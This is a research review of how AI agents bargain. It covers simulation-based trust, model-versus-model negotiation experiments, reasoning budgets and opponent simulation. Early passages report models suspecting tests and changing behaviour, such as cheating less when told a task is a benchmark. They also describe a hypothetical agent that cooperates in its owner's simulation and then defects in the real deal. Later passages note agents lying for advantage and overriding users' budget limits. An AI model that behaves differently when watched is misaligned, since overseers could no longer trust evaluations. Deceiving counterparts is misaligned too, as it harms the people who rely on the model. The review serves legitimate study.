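An agent's doubt about whether it is real can make cooperation possible. Suppose two agents watch a simulation of themselves playing the prisoner's dilemma before they play it once. An agent that has watched the simulation knows that it is real and that its move can't influence the other's, so both defect. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) removes this clue by letting the simulated agents watch a simulation too, and so on, with a 1% chance at each level that the chain ends. Any agent that has to choose a move is then 99% likely to be in a simulation.

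Suppose each agent cooperates unless it has seen a defection, and cares only about the real game. With Fortnow and Whang's payoffs, an agent that defects gains $1 if it is real. If it is simulated, its defection costs its real counterpart $2, because the agents watching will defect too. Cooperation is therefore an equilibrium. But the set-up is equivalent to a game repeated indefinitely, so it also has unfair equilibria. For instance, one agent could demand that the other accept being cheated whenever the number of nested simulations is divisible by ten.

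An agent that deals with much of the outside world is harder to keep in doubt about whether it is being simulated. Kovarik and colleagues imagine two donors who each give a trusted third party a program that reads a list of numbers and returns the amount to donate. These programs can't tell whether a run is real. If they had to send the money from the donors' online bank accounts, the third party would need convincing replicas of the banks' systems. A bargaining agent that can look up prices and check whether a payment has cleared is more like a program that has to send the money itself.

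Current models often suspect that they are being tested. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the blogger cheema (2026) writes that in 43% of the transcripts from Anthropic's audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, the model's internal states suggested that it believed it was being tested and that this affected a choice. But *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, notes that some models say they are in a simulation even in real use.

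If an agent is equally suspicious in the simulation and in the real interaction, its suspicion doesn't help it tell them apart, and the simulation still predicts what it will do. The effect of suspecting a test on behaviour also varies. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found that telling agents they were in an evaluation made no significant difference to their performance on safety tests, but telling them the test's true purpose or a false one shifted their performance substantially, in opposite directions. In a quick experiment with a newer model, however, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) found that one line describing a task as part of a benchmark cut the share of runs in which Claude Fable 5.2 cheated from 34% to 7%.

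In the partial-trust game, an agent that behaves better in tests could prevent a deal even if it seldom recognised them. When Alice simulates, Bob can earn at most $29,400 from an honestly presented robot. A robot that recognised the simulation, cooperated in it and then defected would earn him $100,000 if Alice believed what she saw. If this worked more than 29% of the time, Bob would always send such a robot and Alice would walk out. She would have to spend her budget on making simulations more realistic, because cheaper ones wouldn't change her decision. Bob's robot could use its own budget to look for flaws in them.

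In the sale between the $60 seller and the $100 buyer, recognising the seller's simulation would at first help the buyer's agent to bluff. An agent with a limit of $95 could refuse every price above $61 in the simulation, and a seller that believed the result would charge $61. But a seller that suspected a bluff would ignore the simulation, and a buyer who had really set the limit at $61 could no longer prove it.

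## Do stronger language models get better deals from weaker ones?

The theory of simulation assumes an agent that always finds its best response. Language models often don't, and they rarely have a copy of their counterpart to run. Several research groups have therefore tested how models of unequal ability bargain with each other. In most of these experiments, the stronger agent is a more capable model, usually a larger or newer one, rather than one given more time to think.

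### Haggling over phones, cars and houses

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models negotiate prices for imaginary shoppers and shops. The 50 products were real electronics, vehicles and houses. Both agents saw the retail price, but only the buyer's agent knew the buyer's budget, and only the seller's agent knew the wholesale cost, which GPT-4o had estimated. The buyer's agent made the first offer, and the two had up to 30 rounds to agree.

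Each model played both roles against every model, including itself. They negotiated over each product five times, with budgets ranging from 20% above the retail price to 20% below the seller's cost. There were 81 pairings, with 250 negotiations each. The models ranged from GPT-3.5 and two small versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 to DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3, which work through a problem at length before answering.

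Zhu and colleagues scored buyers by the discount they got from the retail price, and sellers by how small they kept that discount. They also added up each seller's profit over all its sales. A seller can do well on price but poorly on total profit, because holding out for a high price loses customers. o3 got the best prices overall, but as a seller it closed fewer deals than average at every budget. GPT-4.1 made the largest total profit, 13.3 times as much as GPT-3.5, followed by DeepSeek-R1 with 12 times as much. GPT-3.5 closed plenty of deals but earned little on each.

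The seller's model affected the discount much more than the buyer's model did. With GPT-3.5 as the seller, the best and worst buyers' discounts differed by only 2.6 percentage points. With GPT-3.5 as the buyer, the discounts given by the best and worst sellers differed by 14.9 points. The set-up may be part of the reason, since a poor seller can give away its whole margin, but even an excellent buyer doesn't know the seller's cost and can't tell how much further the price could fall.

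To estimate what a mismatch costs, the researchers used DeepSeek-R1 as the strong model and three others as weak ones. They compared 39 negotiations that all seven pairings below completed.

| Buyer | Seller | Discount from retail price | Average payment compared with the equal pairing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.1% | – |
| GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0% | 2% higher |
| Qwen2.5-7B | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.1% | 2% higher |
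| Qwen2.5-14B | DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | 1% higher |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | 17.4% | 14% lower |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-7B | 13.1% | 8% lower |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-14B | 11.3% | 7% lower |

The last column understates the weak sellers' losses because it measures price, not profit. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* gives the worst case as a 14% loss of profit, but the 14% is a fall in price, and the seller's costs stay the same. In the sale between the $60 seller and the $100 buyer, a 14% cut from the even-split price of $80 leaves about $69, which reduces the seller's gain by more than half, from $20 to about $9. A buyer that pays 2% more than $80 loses only $1.60. The average payment in the 39 negotiations was about $1.4 million, so houses probably account for most of these differences.

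DeepSeek-R1 differs from GPT-3.5 in its maker, age and training as well as its ability. The same study made a more controlled comparison using six sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The larger versions got better prices in both roles, whether they faced each other or DeepSeek-R1.

### Mistakes that need no clever opponent

Some agents ignored their users' limits. As a buyer, Qwen2.5-7B went over budget in 11.8% of cases and GPT-3.5 in 6.3%, while DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4.1 did so in about 2%. As sellers, the two weak models sold below cost in 7.9% and 5.8% of cases. Stanford HAI describes an agent with $500 to spend on a $1,000 iPhone that agreed to pay $900. Buyers went over budget only when the budget was below the retail price. In some tests the budget was even below the seller's cost, so the buyer should have walked away.

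Other buyers had budgets above the retail price and ended up paying more than retail. Typically, the seller's agent asked about the budget early on, the buyer's agent revealed it despite being told not to unless necessary, and the seller raised its price to match. These sellers learned the buyer's limit by asking, without the computation needed to simulate the buyer. The DeepSeek models, GPT-4.1, o4-mini and o3 never overpaid this way.

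Across all the models, average discounts shrank by nearly 9 percentage points as buyers' budgets grew. Zhu and colleagues think buyers with plenty of money stop haggling as soon as the price is affordable. That can't be the whole explanation, because a buyer with less than the retail price to spend must either get a discount or leave without a deal.

Weak buyers also had trouble ending negotiations. Qwen2.5-7B was especially prone to keep asking for a lower price until the 30 rounds ran out, even after the seller had named its final price.

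GPT-4o-mini was the most careful buyer in this study and broke its budget in only 0.4% of cases. It did much worse in the supply-chain negotiations in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, where 36% of its negotiations with a copy of itself ended in a contract that lost one side money, usually the buyer. The limit was much harder to check there because a supply-chain buyer has to work out what an order will earn when demand is uncertain, while a shopper's agent only has to compare a price with a budget. All nine models in that study had the same instruction to refuse loss-making deals, but the seven that reason before answering agreed to them in fewer than 3% of negotiations. Whether a weak agent can protect its security value therefore depends on how hard its limit is to calculate, even when its opponent is no stronger.

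### A large and a small model from one company

In the supply-chain game, a seller makes a product for $30 a unit and a buyer resells it for $60. They have ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a total payment. Only the buyer knows whether demand will average 80 units or 40. The best order equals average demand, which gives an expected surplus of about $2,160 at 80 units and about $960 at 40.

Each agent also has a discount factor, the fraction of its payoff that it keeps each round. An agent with a factor of 0.9 loses 10% a round, so it can wait more easily than one with a factor of 0.4, which loses 60%. Both agents know both factors.

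The researchers ran 9,840 negotiations with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The most direct test paired OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with its smaller GPT-5-mini, with 240 negotiations for each assignment of roles. GPT-5.2 earned an average of $931 when it sold to GPT-5-mini, while GPT-5-mini earned an average of $680 when it sold to GPT-5.2. Both figures are for sellers, so the role doesn't explain the $251 difference, but it could reflect the change of seller, the change of buyer or both. The next table separates these effects by adding the negotiations in which each model faced itself, and shows the buyer's average share of the surplus.

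| | GPT-5.2 sells | GPT-5-mini sells |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 buys | 37.9% | 52.3% |
| GPT-5-mini buys | 35.2% | 41.9% |

The stronger model did better as both buyer and seller. Replacing a GPT-5-mini seller with GPT-5.2 left a GPT-5.2 buyer 14.4 points worse off and a GPT-5-mini buyer 6.7 points worse off. Replacing a GPT-5-mini buyer with GPT-5.2 improved the buyer's result by 10.4 points against a GPT-5-mini seller and 2.7 points against a GPT-5.2 seller. The seller's model again mattered more than the buyer's on average, but the difference was much smaller than in Zhu and colleagues' experiment.

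Averaged over the two roles, GPT-5.2 took about 59% of the surplus in the mixed pairings and GPT-5-mini about 41%. Hardly any of the difference came from more valuable deals, since the mixed pairs realised 96.8% of the possible surplus and the equal pairs 96.1%, a gap small enough to be chance. By the fair-share measure, GPT-5.2 exploited GPT-5-mini, although GPT-5-mini was still far better off than with no deal.

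GPT-5.2 seems to have done this by holding out. When it sold to GPT-5-mini, the two took an average of 2.46 rounds to reach a deal, compared with 2.03 when GPT-5-mini was the seller.

Patience mattered more than the choice of model. In the same pairings, the buyer's share ranged from about 26% when only the seller could wait to about 67% when only the buyer could. That is a difference of about 40 points, compared with 17 points between the two mixed pairings. A weaker agent whose owner is in no hurry may well get a better deal than a stronger one under time pressure.

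The discount factor is also just a number in the agent's instructions, so the agent's owner can choose one that doesn't match the true cost of waiting. When the true factor was 0.9, telling GPT-5-mini it was 0.7 raised its average payoff as a buyer by $234, almost as much as the $251 difference between the two sellers. But the researchers picked the best setting after seeing the results, so the gain would probably be smaller in new negotiations.

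*When LLM Agents Negotiate* reports that, in negotiations between copies of the same model, all the factors it considers together explain only about 15% of the variation in the buyer's share. It attributes 90% of that explained variation to patience and only 8% to capability. Neither side was stronger in these negotiations, so the figures can't measure the effect of pairing a stronger model with a weaker one.

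### Differences between providers

The study also paired the three companies' most capable models with each other in 1,440 negotiations, all of which ended in a deal. The table again shows the buyer's share of the surplus, including when a model faced itself.

| | GPT-5.2 sells | Gemini-3-Pro sells | Qwen3-Max sells |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 buys | 37.9% | 43.0% | 66.4% |
| Gemini-3-Pro buys | 54.3% | 53.9% | 79.0% |
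| Qwen3-Max buys | 59.1% | 61.2% | 91.4% |

These models are hard to rank by strength. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max was the best buyer against every seller but the worst seller to every buyer, keeping just 21% of the surplus against Gemini-3-Pro. A firm that tested it only as a buyer would choose it over the other two models and miss how easy it seems to exploit as a seller.

When each model plays both roles equally often, the differences are modest. Google's Gemini-3-Pro gets about 56% of the surplus against GPT-5.2 and 59% against Qwen3-Max, and GPT-5.2 gets about 54% against Qwen3-Max. Gemini-3-Pro's lead over the other companies' best models is about as large as GPT-5.2's lead over the smaller model in its family.

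The models' written reasoning suggests why their results differed so much. Gemini-3-Pro discussed which side would lose less by waiting, and it claimed between 82% and 92% of the surplus in its first offers. GPT-5.2 wrote about fair splits and covering costs. As a seller, Qwen3-Max mostly answered offers by adding a margin to its costs.

Gemini-3-Pro also had the buyer results furthest from the game's equilibrium, because it got more than the equilibrium predicts. An agent can gain by demanding more from opponents who give way easily, as Littman and Stone's Bully did against a learner.

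When the researchers repeated the negotiations between copies of the same model and allowed only numerical offers, the providers kept their general pattern, with Qwen's buyers getting the most. So these styles don't depend only on persuasive language. A few models did shift, such as GPT-5-mini, whose buyers went from 42% of the surplus to 51% without conversation. Differences in training probably produce the styles, but the study can't show which part of training is responsible.

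### One model on top

In *The Illusion of Rationality*, Ríos, Manrique and colleagues (2025) found that one model did better than the rest in three games. They tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4o, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

In the first game, one model tried to sell another an item that cost the seller 40 and was worth 60 to the buyer. Neither knew the other's figure, and the seller spoke first. Each model played 120 games in each role, 20 against each of the six models. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to get more than its opponents in both roles. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the second-best seller but did badly as a buyer. GPT-4.1 mini did poorly in both roles, although its scores on general benchmarks are close to those of GPT-4.1.

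In the next game, one player starts with 100 units and proposes how to divide them. The other can accept or keep negotiating, and both get nothing if they never agree. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept an average of 83 units when it proposed to GPT-4.1 mini, while GPT-4.1 mini kept 57 when it proposed to a copy of itself.

Proposing was a large advantage in this game too. When GPT-4.1 mini proposed to Gemini 2.5 Pro, it kept 58 units, which left the stronger model with at most 42. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 83 units when it proposed to its weakest opponent, but its average over both roles was at most about 63.

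Gemini 2.5 Pro was also better at making demands than at resisting them. When it proposed a split to a copy of itself, it kept 73 units, slightly more than against GPT-4.1 and clearly more than the 67 it kept against Claude Sonnet 4.5. An agent that does well as the proposer isn't necessarily the best choice when the other side proposes.

In the last game, the players swapped items from their own stocks, and each player's score was the change in its number of items. When Gemini 2.5 Pro moved first, none of the other models won more than 7% of games against it. But these models lost less than one item on average, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost only a twentieth of an item. A model can therefore win almost every game while gaining very little, which is a good reason to look at payoffs as well as win rates.

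Ríos and colleagues also examined how much the first price in a sale affects the last. They ran 100 games between copies of the same model, varying the seller's cost from 20 to 40 and the buyer's value from 60 to 80, and expressed both prices as positions between that cost and value. The correlation between the opening and final positions was about 0.78 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.91 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They interpret this as anchoring, a bias towards the first number mentioned. The correlation alone doesn't prove a bias, since it would also appear if buyers bargained every seller down by a similar amount. Either way, a seller that opens higher can expect to end higher, which may be why Gemini-3-Pro's extreme first offers worked so well in the supply-chain study.

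Sellers with quite different costs often opened at 50 or another multiple of five. Ríos and colleagues point out that an opponent might exploit such predictable prices. But they also help the seller, because a buyer can't infer the seller's cost from an opening price that hardly depends on it.

### When a better model doesn't help

*LLM Rationalis?* compared four leading models with human negotiators and found, by contrast, that more capable models did not negotiate better. Its scenarios included six in which one side had more power than the other. A seller with another customer waiting, for instance, should hold out for more than a seller with no alternative. The human negotiators adapted to their situation, but the models stuck to prices at the extremes of the possible range whatever their leverage.

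This contradicts the dominance of models like Gemini 2.5 Pro less than it seems to. An agent that always makes extreme demands will do well against agents that concede, even if it doesn't understand them. But the same habit may lose it the deal against an agent that is equally stubborn or has better alternatives. A model's high average score against other models is therefore weak evidence that it can judge how much a particular counterpart will concede.

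The link between model size and success also depends on the game. *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* (October 2026) reports that size correlated with success at 0.66 in Cournot competition but only 0.12 in Stag Hunt. In Cournot competition, firms choose how much to produce, and the price falls as their total output rises. In Stag Hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only if both go after it, while either can catch a hare alone. Squaring the correlations shows that size accounts for about 44% of the variation in success in Cournot competition and about 1% in Stag Hunt.

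Calculation probably explains much of the difference. A Cournot firm has to predict its rival's output and calculate the most profitable response. In Stag Hunt, the best response is obvious once a player knows what the other will do, so the only difficulty is deciding whether to trust them. A larger model has no better information about that than a smaller one.

A model can even do worse because it reasons further ahead than its rival. *Who Leads and Who Collects* examines markets in which one model raises prices first and loses sales to another that undercuts it. Suppose two sellers each charge $70, and one works out that both would earn more at $90. Raising its price first helps that seller only if its rival matches the increase. If the rival moves only to $85, the rival gets most of the customers.

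### Separating strength from style

When two models negotiate, any difference between them could affect the result. If DeepSeek-R1 gets a better price than GPT-3.5, the reason might be its size, its newer training data, its reasoning before it answers or the bargaining style its developers gave it. Comparisons between models from one company, such as the six sizes of Qwen2.5 or GPT-5.2 against GPT-5-mini, rule out some of these explanations. The stronger model also had an advantage in these comparisons, so differences between providers can't fully explain it. But models from one company can still differ in more than capability, since developers often train their small models differently from their large ones.

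*Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026) separates the effect of size from that of model family by testing models of three sizes from each of three families: Llama, Qwen and models derived from DeepSeek-R1. Each model bargains for 40 simulated days in each role against the same four programs, none of which is a language model. Using the same opponents makes the scores comparable, but it means the study can't show whether one language model exploits another. The time limit is also a confound, because a model that repeatedly fails to answer within 90 seconds forfeits the day and can therefore lose without ever making a bad offer.

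*PieArena* (2026) has language models play business-school negotiation cases against each other, and *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* varies capability and thinking time separately.

An agent's instructions also affect the deals it gets. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a more controlled sequel to *Project Deal*, employees in six offices each told Claude what they liked to read and then sent an agent to trade a book for them. Anthropic re-ran every trading session dozens of times with different Claude models and instructions. The choice of model affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did. But the market fell short mainly because the agents didn't know enough about what their owners wanted, which better bargaining can't fix.

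Evidence from a much larger competition suggests that instructions matter. According to MIT Sloan, participants from more than 40 countries designed agents that took part in over 180,000 negotiations. According to *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, the participants' prompting strategies were a central influence on the results, and warm language helped. The two findings are compatible because the effect of instructions depends on how widely they vary, and hundreds of competitors trying to win will produce a wider range than one research team. Better instructions may be the cheaper improvement for a user who can't afford the strongest model.

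Most of the models in these experiments are also out of date. Developers replaced GPT-3.5, which accounted for the largest losses in Zhu and colleagues' study, long ago, and GPT-5.2 is no longer OpenAI's newest model. More recent evidence may be coming. Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026) reports on a comparison of five leading models but doesn't name the models or the winner.

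Newer models seldom accept contracts that lose them money, but they still split the surplus unequally. GPT-5-mini almost never agreed to such a contract, yet GPT-5.2 got the larger share of the surplus in their deals.

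## Does extra thinking during a negotiation help?

GPT-5.2 got better deals than GPT-5-mini in the supply-chain game, but an owner who wants that advantage has to pay for a different model. Raising the reasoning budget is easier because it only requires changing a setting. Whether this brings a better deal seems to depend on how the agent uses the extra computation.

### Capability and thinking time

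*Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, by Joie Zhang, Danqi Chen, Peter Henderson and Lewis Hammond, varies capability and thinking time separately. More than 30 language models played over 5,000 games in which they divided up items, bargained over treaties, or decided together how to fund shared projects. The researchers also varied how strongly the players' interests conflicted and how many took part, up to ten. They measured capability with LMArena ratings, which are based on people's votes between pairs of answers.

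The Princeton thesis version of *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* measures exploitation by comparing each agent's result with a fair share. In the first two games, the fair share is the Nash bargaining solution. In the funding game, it is Lindahl cost sharing, in which each participant pays in proportion to how much it values the project. Suppose a project costs $90 and is worth $80 to one agent and $40 to another. Their fair contributions would be $60 and $30, so the second agent would gain $10. If the first agent negotiates its contribution down to $55, the second pays $35 and still gains $5, but this is half its fair gain.

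More capable models increased the players' joint gains but also took more from weaker opponents. Play shifted from fair to exploitative above a certain level of capability, which the strongest current models had already passed. Using a more capable agent therefore doesn't guarantee a Pareto improvement, a change that makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. Suppose that in the sale between the $60 seller and the $100 buyer, a better seller's agent finds a delivery option that raises the surplus from $40 to $48, but also raises the seller's share from a half to three quarters. The buyer's gain falls from $20 to $12. At that share, the surplus would have to reach $80, double the original $40, for the buyer to be no worse off.

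When the players' interests conflicted strongly, a more capable model did not always do better. The conference version found that treaty bargaining stayed more stable than the other two games when agents differed in capability, but the thesis found the strongest signs of exploitation in treaties and item allocation, so it is unclear which game protects weaker agents best. In the thesis's preliminary tests with more than two agents, the stronger agents' advantage sometimes grew, partly because of coalitions.

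Larger reasoning-token budgets did not reliably lead to better deals. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* tested GPT-5.2 at low, medium and high reasoning effort in 720 supply-chain negotiations. Every negotiation ended in a deal, and the buyer's share of the surplus stayed between 36.5% and 41.4%, with no significant difference between any two effort levels. The study lists one effort level per negotiation, which suggests that both agents had the same one. If so, the benefits of extra reasoning to each side, if any, could have cancelled out.

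More effort shortened the average negotiation from 2.95 rounds at low effort to 2.53 at high effort. Payoffs in this game shrink every round. If the reduction in rounds was the same for all agents, it would raise the payoff of an agent that loses 10% a round by about 4.5%, and that of an agent that loses 60% a round by nearly half. Extra thinking can therefore be worthwhile even when it leaves the split unchanged.

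### Why longer thinking may not improve the price

One likely reason is that thinking can't supply private facts, such as the buyer's $100 limit. The seller's agent can learn about this limit from the buyer's offers and replies, but not by reasoning before the first offer. Thinking should help more when the agents already have the facts and the hard part is working out what follows from them. For example, when two copies of a model have to cooperate on a complicated task, turning on reasoning can improve their results considerably, though at several times the cost.

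Better arithmetic doesn't necessarily produce a better split either. In *PieArena*, GPT-5.2 always calculated its own payoff correctly from the final terms of a deal, while GPT-4.1 did so only 5% of the time. Yet GPT-5.2 averaged 50% of the surplus and GPT-4.1 averaged 48%. Across 3,270 deals with several terms, being more accurate than the opponent did not predict a larger share. Agents that lied more than their opponents did tend to get a larger share, but one extra false claim per message was associated with only about 3 more percentage points of the surplus.

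An agent may also understand its counterpart but fail to use what it knows. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026), Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues told some agents what the other side wanted. These agents described the preferences accurately and early in their reasoning, but did not reliably get better deals. The researchers attribute this to the agents often responding to what the other side valued without asking for something they themselves valued in return. For example, a seller's agent that knows the buyer needs fast delivery might offer it for free instead of charging for it.

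A larger reasoning budget doesn't help when an agent fails to act on what it has worked out. *Budget, Readout or Reasoning?* (2026) gave small models exact token budgets for bidding in auctions and measured the effect in dollars. Some models calculated which option was best and then chose another. The same reasoning could also lead to different bids, depending on whether the researchers closed the reasoning section before asking for a bid.

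Training may also be part of the explanation. In *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out that reasoning models learn to think mostly from tasks such as mathematics and coding, which have no opponent. They ask whether this kind of thinking is enough for a game in which the right move depends on what another player does.

A "larger thinking budget" means different things for different models. *Diversity Without Fidelity* (2026), which compares negotiating agents with and without private reasoning, had to use an effort level for Gemini and GPT-5.2 but an on/off switch for DeepSeek. The companies also hide the reasoning text from the researchers. An average over many models could therefore conceal a benefit for some of them.

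### No strategy is best against everyone

Liu and colleagues, at Google Research and the University of Maryland, used the extra computation to predict how a particular opponent would behave. They first proved that no single policy is best against every opponent, so such predictions can help.

The proof uses an opponent that reacts to the exact wording of a message. Suppose a seller's agent can choose among 1,000 opening messages. Whatever its policy, it sends at least one of them with a probability of at most 1 in 1,000. The buyer accepts any price it can afford if the offer comes with that message, and walks away otherwise. A seller that always sent the message could take the whole surplus, while the original seller gets at most a thousandth of that on average. The same construction defeats any other policy, using a message which that policy rarely sends.

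No real buyer behaves like this, and even an agent that adapts would struggle to find the right message among thousands. The proof rules out the possibility that one policy is best against every opponent, but it doesn't show that ordinary opponents differ enough to make adapting worthwhile. To investigate that, Liu and colleagues tested seven instructions against each other, including ones that told the agent to be cunning, desperate, fair or purely rational, and found that none was consistently the best.

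Language models also didn't adapt well on their own. When two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash bargained 20 times in a row with a full record of their earlier deals, their results in the last five rounds were usually much like those in the first five.

### How an agent can simulate its opponent

The method is based on fictitious play, an old procedure for learning in repeated games. A player counts how often its opponent has chosen each action, treats these frequencies as the opponent's strategy, and plays a best response. In matching pennies, if the mismatcher has shown heads in six of ten rounds, the matcher assumes a 60% chance of heads and shows heads. Randomizing its choices slightly keeps the player from becoming predictable. With suitable randomness, the player's average shortfall from the best fixed strategy in hindsight shrinks in proportion to 1/√T over T rounds, so it is about ten times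 smaller after 10,000 rounds than after 100.

Counting doesn't work for conversations, because an opponent rarely sends the same message twice. An agent can't compare every possible reply either. Liu and colleagues therefore use language models to approximate both steps. Before each message, the agent does the following:

1. It gives a second language model the record of past negotiations and asks it to play the opponent. This model first summarises how the opponent tends to behave. Where it is unsure, its instructions are to assume the reply that is best for the agent, which encourages the agent to try things it hasn't tried before.
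2. The agent drafts several different strategies, usually five, and writes a message for each. One might propose an even split and another might match the opponent's concessions.
3. It plays out the rest of the negotiation from each message, with the second model answering as the opponent, and records the payoff.
4. It sends the message that led to the highest payoff. After the real opponent replies, it starts again.

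Unlike the simulator in the theory of costly simulation, the agent doesn't need a copy of its opponent, but it needs some history of interacting with that opponent. Its predictions improved as the history grew. The researchers tested the predictions by comparing the message that did best against the simulated opponent with the one that did best against the real opponent.

Mistakes in the opponent model limit what the agent can gain. Suppose the opponent moves five times in a negotiation and the model's probabilities are off by at most one percentage point each time. A policy that is best against the model then falls short of the best policy against the real opponent by at most 10% of the maximum payoff. (The paper's formula gives 5%, but it leaves out a factor of two. The model can overrate the policy the agent chooses and also underrate the one it should have chosen.)

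### What the simulations gained

Liu and colleagues tested the method in a buyer–seller game and an exchange game. In the buyer–seller game, the buyer had a budget of 63 and the seller had a cost of 43, so the surplus was 20. The agent using the method always moved second, which was the less favourable turn. In the exchange game, each player had 25 units of one good, which it valued at 0.5 a unit, and 5 units of another, which it valued at 2.5 a unit. The other player's holdings and values were reversed. If both traded away all of the good they valued less, each would gain 50. The agent using the method moved first in some tests of this game and second in others. Its opponents usually ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash and remembered earlier rounds.

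The next table shows how much each kind of extra computation improved three models' results in the buyer–seller game, compared with the same model answering directly. Llama has no thinking mode.

| Model and role | Thinking mode | Another model picks the best draft | Simulation inside one long answer | Opponent simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 buys | +2.0 | +0.7 | 0.0 | +3.0 |
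| Claude Sonnet 4 sells | −1.5 | +2.1 | +1.4 | +2.8 |
| Qwen3 buys | −0.4 | +4.1 | +2.6 | +10.0 |
| Qwen3 sells | +11.2 | +18.1 | +11.1 | +18.5 |
| Llama 3.3 buys | – | −1.8 | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Llama 3.3 sells | – | +10.6 | +5.3 | +14.7 |

The paper doesn't give a unit for these figures, but they are probably percentages of the surplus, since a gain of 18.5 would otherwise be almost the whole surplus of 20. Each figure is an average of ten runs with a margin of about one to three points, so the differences between methods are small for Claude but substantial for Qwen as a buyer.

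Opponent simulation came first in every row. Across both games, it was the best method in 11 of 12 comparisons, all except Llama moving second in the exchange game. Simulation accounted for only part of the gain. When Qwen was the seller, having another model choose among the drafts worked almost as well. Generating five messages independently instead of brainstorming them reduced the gain from 18.5 to 11.6, so having varied options was important too.

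Thinking mode had inconsistent effects. It made Claude a worse seller and Qwen a much better one. In the exchange game, it raised Claude's result by 27 points when Claude moved first, nearly as much as opponent simulation did. That fits the idea that thinking helps when the hard part is working out a good trade, but thinking lowered Qwen's result by 7 points in the same position.

The method also did better than three earlier techniques for learning from past games: giving the agent advice from a critic, reminding it of its good and bad decisions, and predicting the opponent's private limit. It still worked when the opponent's cost or budget changed every round, so the agent wasn't just remembering the last price.

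An agent can use more tokens on this method by searching deeper or by searching wider, which means comparing more candidate messages. With Gemini, two candidates improved the result by 4.3 points, four by 12.1 and ten by 12.7, so nearly all of the benefit came from the first four. Four candidates took about 11 times as many tokens as answering directly, and ten took about 29 times as many. Llama's improvement kept growing, from 8.8 points with four candidates to 14.6 with ten, but the margins of error were wide.

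A deeper search makes the agent's later moves in each simulation more realistic, because the simulated agent runs its own simulations before those moves instead of answering directly. Repeating this would eventually lead to a best response to the opponent model, but the number of simulations multiplies with each level. If the agent has five candidates and four later moves, the first level takes five simulated negotiations, and the second adds about 5 × 4 × 5 = 100 more. Liu and colleagues compared wider and deeper searches in the buyer–seller game, but used a single level in most of their experiments because deeper searches take so much computation. A deeper search also can't correct a mistaken opponent model.

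The simulations can run at the same time, so a wider search needs more hardware but little extra time. An agent with a large budget could therefore search more widely even when its counterpart expects a quick reply.

### Tools for tracking and planning

Helping the agent keep track of the negotiation takes less extra computation. With the tools in *PieArena*, the model writes two private notes before each message. The first records both sides' offers and what the opponent seems to want, with guesses labeled as guesses. The second contains a goal for the round and a draft offer. If an employer offered a $40,000 signing bonus and later reduced it to $25,000, the notes remind the job candidate's agent to ask for the $40,000 again.

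The researchers tested 13 models on business-school cases, with and without these tools. In one test, each model negotiated a job offer with a copy of itself 20 times and was scored on the share of the possible joint gain that the pair achieved. Pairs of business students averaged 87%. In another test, different models negotiated with each other in three cases, and each was scored on its average share of the surplus.

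| Model | Joint gain with a copy, without tools | Joint gain with a copy, with tools | Share against other models, without tools | Share against other models, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 96% | 97% | 58% | 60% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 95% | 95% | 55% | 56% |
| Grok-3 | 85% | 96% | 50% | 54% |
| ERNIE-4.5 | 81% | 89% | 40% | 47% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81% | 90% | 48% | 43% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80% | 90% | 54% | 50% |
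| o4-mini-high | 78% | 86% | 41% | 37% |

The tools helped weaker models find good deals much more than they helped the strongest models, which had little room to improve. Six models did significantly worse than the students without the tools, but none did with them.

The tools had a less even effect on how the models divided the surplus. Both sides had the tools in these negotiations, so one model could gain share only if others lost it. Baidu's ERNIE-4.5 gained 7 percentage points, while GPT-4.1 lost 5 and o4-mini-high lost 4. The gap in average share between the best and worst models widened from 18 points to 23, although *PieArena* concludes that the tools narrowed the gaps between models. The tools can thus help a weak model create a better deal without helping it keep a larger share of the surplus.

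The notes also gave weaker models more to read. Claude Sonnet 4.5 calculated its own payoff correctly in 80% of cases without the tools and 57% with them, while GPT-5.2 stayed at 100%. The researchers think the longer text burdened models that were already handling complicated scoring rules.

A test against people better shows what happens when only one side gets help. Students sold a property to GPT-5, with a surplus of $200,000 to divide. GPT-5 took an average of $116,000 without the tools and $125,000 with them. That difference could easily be due to chance, since there were only 34 negotiations of each kind. A leading model may have little to gain from such tools when price is the only issue.

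### Warmth and preparation

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest test of different instructions, a competition at MIT. Its 278 participants wrote instructions for 451 agents, which took part in 180,098 negotiations. In the final round, every agent negotiated with every other agent twice in each of three cases: a rental contract, a job and the price of a chair. The organisers judged the agents on how much they gained, how much joint value they created, how satisfied their counterparts were, and how quickly they finished.

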